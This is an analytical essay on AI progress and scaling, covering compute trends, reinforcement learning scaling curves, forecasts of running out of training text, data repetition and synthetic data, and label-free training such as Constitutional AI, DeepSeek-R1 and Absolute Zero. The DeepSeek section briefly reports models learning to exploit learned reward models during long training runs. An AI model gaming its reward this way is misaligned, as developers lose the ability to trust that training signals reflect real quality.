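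### What can raise a score

That difference between harnesses required no additional training. A score can also rise because the model is larger, reasons for longer before answering, was trained with a better method, or was trained on similar tasks. A laboratory that built thousands of puzzle games and trained its model on them would probably raise the model's ARC-AGI-3 score, but it would be using more training material to do so. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, as Epoch disclosed in 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but it is a reason to check the results against other tests.

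The gains therefore refute the claim that current methods had stopped working in 2025, but they are little evidence of how much data those methods need. Epoch AI built a more direct test, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure how quickly a model improves with practice. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the results, published in July, suggest AI struggles to learn from experience. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, so newer models may do better.

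### Less pre-training, more of everything else

The strongest apparent evidence for a slowdown came from training compute. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the old pattern would have required about 10²⁷ operations to pre-train GPT-5.

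OpenAI didn't have enough spare chips for the run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that the company had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. The run would have occupied around half of them for three months, while OpenAI also needed chips to answer users' requests and run experiments. He thought a hundredfold jump in compute every two years was unrealistic, because it requires capacity to grow tenfold each year. A jump every three years requires a little under fivefold annual growth, which he considered ambitious but perhaps feasible. At the long-run rate of fourfold a year, a hundredfold jump would take about three years and four months.

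OpenAI had also found cheaper ways to improve a model after pre-training. It could in principle have applied these to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI explains that this training needs a lot of testing and carefully designed data, and that experiments on a larger model take more time and compute. OpenAI had little time because competitors were ahead in programming. Epoch thinks OpenAI instead scaled up the later training stages on a smaller model as far as it could before the release.

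A company can therefore use less compute for pre-training even as its total compute grows. Suppose it has 100 units of compute one year and uses 50 to pre-train a model. The next year it has 300 units and uses only 40 for pre-training. That leaves 260 units for reinforcement learning, experiments, synthetic data and serving users, up from 50. Anyone who looked only at pre-training would wrongly conclude that the company was cutting back.

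In late 2026 OpenAI published rare evidence of what its pre-training had achieved. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well successive models predict held-out text from the company's internal codebase. The loss per token, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric average) probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent.

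Most of that improvement came late. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 on. But the ECI rose 27 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the losses are accurate, better text prediction can't account for much of that rise, so it must have come mainly from the later training stages and longer reasoning. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a small part of it to AI doing the research.

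Part of the flat stretch may be an illusion. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict, which could hide progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of held-out data. Microsoft has at least provided a comparison from outside OpenAI. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data with the same tokens, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

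By design, the loss also misses a lot, including the large gains in capability from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows how low it can go. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate. But the loss does show that pre-training, which many people had dismissed in 2025, was producing large gains again a year later.

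### How fast do algorithms improve?

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold, mainly because they measure different things.

| Reduction in compute each year | What it measures | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | Reaching the same loss in predicting text | 1/9 |
| About 6 times, with a very wide range | Reaching the same level on a broad capability index | 1/36 |
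| 16 to 60 times | Catching up with a level that other developers have already reached | 1/256 to 1/3,600 |

The lowest figure corresponds to the eight-month halving time that Shah and colleagues used. It covers pre-training, including some of the gain from adopting the transformer, but leaves out most of what happens afterwards. The second estimate is based on a broad capability index that includes the later stages, so it is unsurprisingly higher. The range is wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and few models allow a clean comparison.

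Matching an existing capability is much easier than reaching it first. The second developer knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train a small model on a stronger model's answers. These high rates explain why a cheap model can soon match last year's best, but they don't mean that frontier laboratories become 60 times more efficient each year. They are also poor evidence that models need less data. A model that learns from millions of answers written by a larger one saves compute by using more synthetic data, and the larger model's own training data helped produce those answers.

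It is hard to say how much of the ECI's rise came from compute, because the rate of algorithmic improvement is uncertain. Suppose capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and physical compute grows fourfold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, physical compute accounts for 56 percent of the progress (ln 4 / ln 12). If they improve sixfold, it accounts for 44 percent (ln 4 / ln 24). In both cases, physical compute explains a large share of the progress, but not all of it.

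### The curve of reinforcement learning

Pre-training has had scaling laws since 2020, while developers long had to guess what more reinforcement learning would bring. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to make it predictable in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (an hour's work by one graphics chip) training models on problems with checkable answers. They then fitted a curve to the share of unseen problems that the models solved:

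R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

- R is the success rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, the model achieves half of the total gain at M, 91 percent at ten times M, and 99 percent at a hundred times M. The last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 percent of the total gain.

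Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run and correctly predicted the second half. They found that many design choices change how fast a model approaches its ceiling, while a few change the ceiling itself. Calculating the network's final outputs more precisely, for example, raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings than their rivals, so a laboratory relying on them would have chosen the wrong method.

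The performance ceiling depends on the model being trained. When the team applied the same recipe to a much larger model, that model overtook the small one's final performance with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer that reaches the flat part of the curve can therefore start again with a stronger base model, so better pre-training and more reinforcement learning can complement each other. The experiments mostly involved mathematics, and nobody has publicly shown that the same curve fits agents that work on a task for hours.

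### Ord's objection

Ord accepts that reinforcement learning works but thinks it scales badly. His argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show the model's score on a mathematics competition rising with more reinforcement learning and with more compute for each answer. On a logarithmic scale, the line for reinforcement learning rises about half as steeply as the line for compute per answer, so a hundredfold increase in training raised the score about as much as a tenfold increase in thinking time.

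He combines this with earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in compute per answer improves capability about as much as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, the typical step from one GPT generation to the next. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as compute per answer does, matching that step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

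The early increases in reinforcement learning compute were affordable because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by 100 only doubles the total. Multiplying it by 100 again makes the total about 50 times larger. The later training stages now rival pre-training in compute, as Genewein and colleagues reported, so the period of affordable increases may already be over. Longer reasoning, by contrast, adds to the cost of every answer the model gives.

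The millionfold figure is rough because it rests on one test, one family of models, and graphs that OpenAI published without units on the axes. It also treats training and thinking time as separate uses of compute, although these models learned to use long chains of reasoning productively through reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues show that the recipe and the base model matter a great deal, so o1's curve may not describe its successors. But even if Ord's exact ratio is wrong, another hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would be expensive once it makes up half of the training cost.

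He expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. The steady rise of the ECI through September 2026 is consistent with that forecast but isn't evidence for it. Reinforcement learning could already be giving diminishing returns while improved pre-training compensates, and OpenAI's published losses fit that explanation. In that case, progress will slow only when both give diminishing returns, or when developers can no longer pay for larger runs.

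### A measurable slowdown

A few months without a new record would prove little. GPT-4 held the top ECI score from March 2023 to February 2024, and the acceleration came shortly afterwards. A useful test has to cover a longer period and use a numerical threshold chosen in advance.

Epoch's trend line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 166 to 176 for a new record-setting model released on that date. GPT-6 Astra has already scored 167, so the record can't fall below that range before 2027. By the end of 2027, the record would be about 186 if it grew by 14 points a year from Astra's score, and about 176 if it grew half as fast. That ten-point difference should be visible, because it is larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

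The two values compared must come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch re-estimates all the scores as new results arrive. The index also needs tests that the best models still often fail, because a shortage of hard questions would make progress look slower than it is. FrontierMath Tier 4 is no longer hard enough, so the index will need new benchmarks.

A lower score could also result from smaller budgets rather than from compute becoming less useful. OpenAI's loss figures offer one way to distinguish the two. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If models reach that range and hardly improve at anything else, better text prediction will no longer be making them more capable. For the approach as a whole, the clearest sign of diminishing returns would be a best ECI score below 176 at the end of 2027, even though total training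 compute had kept growing about fourfold a year.

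## Whether the supply of text limits further scaling

Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with four times as much compute should double both its model's size and the amount of training text. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the text would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year (√5). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the web's growth at only about 3 percent a year. If these trends continue, developers will run short of text at some point. However, the best-known forecast of when this will happen has already moved by four years, and developers have several ways to get more out of the text they have.

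### Two forecasts of the date

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that AI developers would use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024. They expected lower-quality text to last until at least 2030. They estimated a chance of about 20 percent that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues originally estimated the supply of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. By then, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text can train a model better than curated collections do, and that a model can be trained on the same text several times without much loss. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos,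 Ho and colleagues therefore raised their estimate and moved the most likely date for running out to 2028.

The new estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes of text per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

All three numbers are uncertain. The team simulated that uncertainty and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough to use, then increased the result a few-fold to allow for training on the same text more than once. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

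To estimate demand, Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections. One extends the past growth of training datasets, which was 2.4-fold a year and had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The other derives the amount of text from the available compute C, on the assumption of 20 tokens per parameter:

D = √(20 × C / 6).

There is an 80 percent probability that demand for training text overtakes supply between 2026 and 2032. If developers train on five times as many tokens per parameter, which makes a model cheaper to run, the date moves to 2027. With a hundred times as many, it would have been 2025.

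The 2022 forecast has clearly failed, mainly because its definition of good text was too narrow, but it is too early to judge the revised one. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they will reach about 58 trillion in 2026, or a fifth of the effective stock. At the 2.2-fold growth implied by Epoch's latest compute figures, they would reach 300 trillion in 2028, as forecast. Leading laboratories rarely publish the size of their datasets, so outsiders can't check whether they are growing at either rate. They may well be growing more slowly, since OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 and shifted its effort to the later training stages.

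Some people in the industry think the good text has already run out. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, claimed in January 2025 that developers had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before, but gave no figures, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. There are more concrete signs that particular kinds of text are scarce. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体, in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), reported in July that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical and mathematical text, good code and languages other than English as acutely short. The blogger willdepue, in *A Stargate for Data*, notes that AI systems usually do worst in subjects the web covers thinly.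 A developer could therefore run out of useful material in one field long before it had used the whole web.

Other stores of data exist, but they are less helpful than their size suggests:

| Source | Estimated stock, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, the main public archive of web pages | 130 |
| All indexed web pages | 510 |
| All text on the internet, including private platforms | 3,100 |
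| Images, converted to an equivalent number of text tokens | 300 |
| Video, converted in the same way | 1,350 |

Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using private posts and messages would postpone the shortage of text by only about a year and a half, and doing so would violate the privacy of the people who wrote them. Paying people to write isn't practical either. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

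Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately. Developers can keep enlarging a model while its dataset stays the same size. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that compute could increase up to a hundredfold this way before the gains level off. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that limit in about three years.

### What a model learns from reading twice

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so it depends on how much a model learns from text it has seen before. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* with about 400 training runs, the largest of which had almost 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens. They kept the form of the Chinchilla equation but replaced the number of training tokens with an effective number, D′:

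D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

- U is the number of unique tokens.
- R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so four passes mean R = 3.
- R* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. The team's estimate is about 15.

For four passes, the formula gives D′ = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))), or about 3.7 times the unique data, which is almost as good as having four times as much unique text. For forty passes, it gives D′ = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15))), or only about 15 times the unique data. The fourth pass adds about 85 percent as much as a pass through new text, and the fortieth adds about 8 percent. D′ cannot exceed 16 times U, however often the model repeats the text.

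The experiments support the first part of this curve well. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on a single pass through 178 billion different tokens.

The formula is unreliable for heavy repetition because it implies that another pass through the text can never make a model worse. But a model eventually overfits, memorising peculiarities of its training text and getting worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff's team saw this happen but, as Kim and colleagues note, removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the formula.

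### Spending compute to save text

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained ordinary transformers with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, more passes over the text improved the models at first and then harmed them, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 600 million.

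Their first remedy was regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data. They used weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, so that a parameter stays large only if it remains useful. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one. With weight decay set this high, and the learning rate and number of passes through the data adjusted to match, larger models were consistently better than smaller ones.

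They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model picks up different patterns.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data the usual method would need for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, with the best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1 times |
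| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since nobody can train an infinitely large model. The best models actually trained saved somewhat less data. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model performed as if it had 2.09 times the data, and an ensemble of five performed as if it had 3.75 times.

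An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. To avoid this, the team used distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size without distillation, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

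To see whether the savings would last with more text, Kim and colleagues repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted the lowest loss of each method with the equation

L = E + A/D^α.

Suppose two methods have the same E and α but different numerators, A₁ for the usual method and A₂ for the better one. They reach the same loss when A₁/D₁^α = A₂/D₂^α, which rearranges to

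D₁/D₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α).

The right-hand side does not depend on the amount of text, so the better method saves the same proportion of data at every scale. The fitted exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24. With α = 0.235, cutting the numerator to 0.7 of its value reduces the data needed by a factor of (1/0.7)^(1/0.235), or about 4.6. The saving is so large because the loss falls slowly with more text, so matching even a modest improvement in method takes a lot more text.

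The weak point is the assumption that E is the same across methods. The fitted values ranged from 1.89 to 1.96, and the team treats the difference as noise. That would be risky for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. On these figures, the usual method's data term would be about 0.13 at that scale and the better method's advantage about 0.04, so a real difference of 0.07 in E could cancel the whole gain. Fifteen trillion tokens is also more than 9,000 times the largest amount in the experiment.

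The method needs an enormous amount of compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times the size recommended under Chinchilla's rule for 200 million tokens, and it was trained on them for eight passes. This took about 1,100 times as much compute as a single pass with a model of the recommended size. No frontier laboratory could do this with all its text today, but it is more realistic for specialised subjects with small datasets. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on all 73 billion. Part of that gain came from better training settings, which the 73-billion-token run didn't use.

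### How many passes for how large a model?

Most developers have limited compute as well as limited text, and have to choose between a larger model and more passes. Muennighoff's team recommended putting slightly more of any extra compute into passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, came to the opposite conclusion in May. They went back to the original Chinchilla equation, counted repeated tokens at full value, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

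P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters and P a fitted constant. Overfitting gets worse with more repeats, a larger model or less unique text.

Lovelace and colleagues compared three formulas by training the model each one gave for 500 million unique tokens and the same compute. They measured prediction error as perplexity, which is lower for better models. Chinchilla's formula gave 700 million parameters and ten passes through the data, and the model reached a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff's gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, with a perplexity of 19.3. Their own gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, with a perplexity of 17.7. They also found that strong weight decay reduced P by about 70 percent, which supports Kim's main result with a different dataset.

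In June, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added another form of regularisation in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Their models predict the next word twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with randomly hidden words. This makes it harder for the models to rely on memorised phrases. Added to strong weight decay, it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The team also found that having too little text hurts larger models more, whereas in the Chinchilla equation the effect is the same for every size.

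In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (July 2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis estimated how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one. By their estimate, a repeated token's value falls as models get larger and as the amount of unique text per parameter increases. They conclude that the popular rule of four passes over the same text suits only models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should be trained with fewer passes.

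Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, dispute part of this. They found that repeats keep more of their value when a model trains on more tokens per parameter. They think the results differ because of the method. Qin and colleagues inferred the value of a repeat from a fitted formula, while Chai and Xiong compared each run with measured runs on new text. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the formula's predicted loss becomes a large error in the inferred amount of data.

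They also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. In their experiments, the harm from repeating text depends almost entirely on one quantity, z = R × N/U, where R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. Repetition worsens a model's predictions by roughly 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte of text. For a model that makes four passes, that is about 0.003 with 20 unique tokens per parameter, which is barely measurable, and about 0.03 with two. So when researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of passes hardly changed. When every model had the same text, the best number fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to four at 2 billion. A developer that keeps enlarging its models after running out of new text is in the second situation.

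Even with the same number of passes, training on one portion of the text many times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

All of these tests used small models:

| Work | Parameters | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues, May | 15 million to 1 billion, with a check at 2.2 billion | 50 million to 6 billion |
| Xu and colleagues, June | 72 million to 1.4 billion | 100 to 400 million |
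| Qin and colleagues, July | 14 to 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion |
| Chai and Xiong, September | 23 to 361 million, with further tests up to 2 billion | 1 billion in the tests of larger models |

Qin's advice for models of 3 billion parameters and above is therefore an extrapolation. There is stronger evidence that repeating text eventually does harm, and does so sooner when a larger model is trained on the same text, as Lovelace's team and Chai and Xiong agree.

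### Filtering and rewriting

Filtering leaves developers with less text but makes each token more useful. In one study that Villalobos and colleagues describe, researchers used standard filters to cut raw web text to a fifth of its size, then discarded half of the remaining documents based on how predictable a model found them. The final tenth gave the best results, and using the rest seemed to be no better than repeating that tenth. Muennighoff's team found that filtering helped mainly with noisy collections. They gained more by adding computer code, which could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests of ordinary language. No single filter is best for everything, because, as Schmidt and colleagues conclude, the most useful examples depend on the task and the budget.

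Developers can also have a model rewrite the text they already have. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce up to 16 versions of each document, as questions, FAQs, mathematics problems or tables. The wording changes but the content stays roughly the same, so a new model gains less by memorising exact phrases. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting worked better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and worse for those above about 190 million. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that rewriting becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters.

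That limit may be due more to the small rewriting model than to the method. Qin and colleagues cite another study in which replacing about 30 percent of the training text with rephrased text made training five to ten times faster. But faster training doesn't necessarily mean that less human text is needed. The rewriting model had itself learned from trillions of tokens, and some of that knowledge may have passed into the rephrased text.

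### When models learn from models

Rewriting keeps each generated document tied to a human original. If developers instead train models on text that other models wrote from scratch, and repeat this over several generations, the output can become repetitive and inaccurate. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this failure, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) explains that rare cases disappear first and the output drifts towards the average.

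Sampling is part of the reason. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence in a million, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes a million sentences, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact ((1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000). If none does, a successor trained only on those sentences cannot recover it. Real models also make systematic errors, which the next generation inherits and adds to.

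Collapse depends heavily on what happens to the human text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two policies in 2024. In a simple mathematical model, replacing all the data with newly generated data in each generation makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. Keeping all earlier data and adding to it multiplies the original error by at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

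which never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is ten times its original size under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

Kim and colleagues offer more direct evidence that mixing real and generated text can help. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on real text, had it generate more, and trained an identical new model on both. With no additional human text, the new model performed better than the first and matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They attribute this to the two models together acting like a small ensemble. They tested only one generation, so the result doesn't show that a developer could repeat the process indefinitely.

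According to The AI Downside, the Pew Research Center found in August 2026 that AI appeared to have helped write over a third of the pages put online since ChatGPT came out. Detection tools make mistakes, and a page that a person wrote with some help from a model may be good training material. Still, OpenAI alone was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. A developer that keeps the older human text is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. The risk is greater for knowledge of recent events and discoveries, which the older text doesn't cover.

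Generated data works best where a program can reject wrong answers, as in mathematics and programming. Filtering out the errors can make the data better than the average output of the model that produced it. Most other writing has no such test, and Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute warned of diminishing returns, according to TRT World.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

Children show that a language can be learned from far fewer words than current models use. Researchers estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is between 140,000 and 500,000 times as many as a child hears by that age. For GPT-3 in 2020, the ratio was between about 3,000 and 10,000. The largest saving in Kim's experiments was fivefold, and it would take about eight such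 savings, compounded, to reduce Llama 3's training text to the amount a child hears.

But Llama 3 learned dozens of languages, several programming languages and a vast number of facts, so the comparison should be between similar abilities. In 2021, Yian Zhang and colleagues measured how much text different abilities require by training the same kind of transformer on different amounts of it. They found that 10 to 100 million words were enough to learn most of the features of grammar and meaning that they tested, but common-sense knowledge took billions. A child gets much of that knowledge by seeing and handling things.

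BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT from the University of Oslo, is a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The organisers found that entries using more compute generally did better, which agrees with Kim's results. In a separate track that combined text with images, no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. In 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the data, because no child hears the same conversations hundreds of times.

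The gap between children and models proves that a much more efficient learner exists, but it doesn't show which of the child's advantages matters most. Brains differ from transformers in their wiring, how they learn, what evolution has built into them, and how they get information. A child, for example, can ask a question and get an answer that addresses what they just misunderstood. Kim's savings and GPT-BERT's win came from better training of ordinary or lightly modified transformers, so part of the models' need for text results from how developers train them.

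Architecture could still account for some of the rest. Convolutional networks needed fewer images than vision transformers because of the assumptions built into their design, and a new design for language might reduce the need for text in the same way. The natural test is to train it and a transformer on the same 100 million words, but the comparison is only fair if the transformer is trained well. Diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, seemed to learn more from limited text, but most of the difference disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of model with strong weight decay.

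## How far models can train without human labels

After pre-training, somebody or something has to decide which of a model's answers are good. For InstructGPT, contractors made these decisions. Researchers have since replaced many human ratings with written principles, programs that check answers, and finally tasks and answers that the model produces itself. These methods have all worked to some extent, but they still depend on things people supply.

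### Written principles instead of ratings

In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic took an early step with *Constitutional AI*, which aimed to train a model to handle harmful requests well without people labelling harmful answers. The team wrote 16 short principles, most of which asked for the less harmful or more ethical answer. The model answered requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the team fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. The model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The team trained a reward model on these choices, as InstructGPT's had been trained on contractors' rankings.

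The model made 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness in this way. The team still used 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and people had written 42,496 of the provocative requests. A page of principles therefore replaced human ratings only for harmlessness. The model could apply the principles only because it had already learned from human text and ratings what words like "harmful" usually mean.

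### A program as the judge

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested how far reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could go. It started from a model with 671 billion parameters that it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It then trained a version called R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning. In each step of reinforcement learning, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Programs checked whether its answers were correct and whether it had kept its reasoning separate from its answers. DeepSeek didn't use a learned reward model because it had found that models learn to exploit reward models in long training runs.

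The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. It gives attempt i an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and two are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, but limits how much one update can change these probabilities. If only one attempt in eight is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rarer success has more influence.

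R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When it answered each question 16 times and gave the most common answer, it scored 86.7 percent. (The paper's first version gave 71.0 percent instead of 77.9, as do early accounts such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).) The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

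People no longer had to demonstrate reasoning or rate answers, but DeepSeek still needed questions with reliable solutions. Its reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, as well as programming tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from those models and the human feedback used to train them.

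### The human data that came back

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general questions. For the final R1, DeepSeek therefore brought back human annotators, who rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A model used their versions as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. This produced a few thousand examples for an initial round of fine-tuning. After more reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems that the model itself had solved. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and some of these examples were reused from an earlier DeepSeek model's training.

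A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, judged 66,000 pairs of answers to train the helpfulness reward. DeepSeek used both rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training longer with them led the model to exploit them.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
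| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred over a reference answer) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The later stages barely changed the mathematics score but made R1 far better at following instructions and giving answers people want. These stages also included more programming data and more reinforcement learning, so the table does not isolate the effect of human work. An intermediate result isolates it a little better. After DeepSeek added the small set of rewritten examples to training, instruction following rose to 71.7 percent while the AIME score fell to 59.0. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the set's small size. Further reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss.

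### A model that sets its own tasks

Someone still had to collect R1-Zero's questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this work too by having one model write and solve programming problems. Each problem consists of a program, an input, and the resulting output. The model sees two of these and has to work out the third. In the hardest variant, it sees several inputs and outputs with a short description, and has to write the program.

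1. The model proposes a program and an input, after seeing some of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.
2. Python runs the program twice. If it finishes without an error, gives the same output both times and uses no forbidden software, the problem is valid and the output is known.
3. The model tries to solve the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
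4. Training rewards the model for solving problems and also for proposing useful ones.

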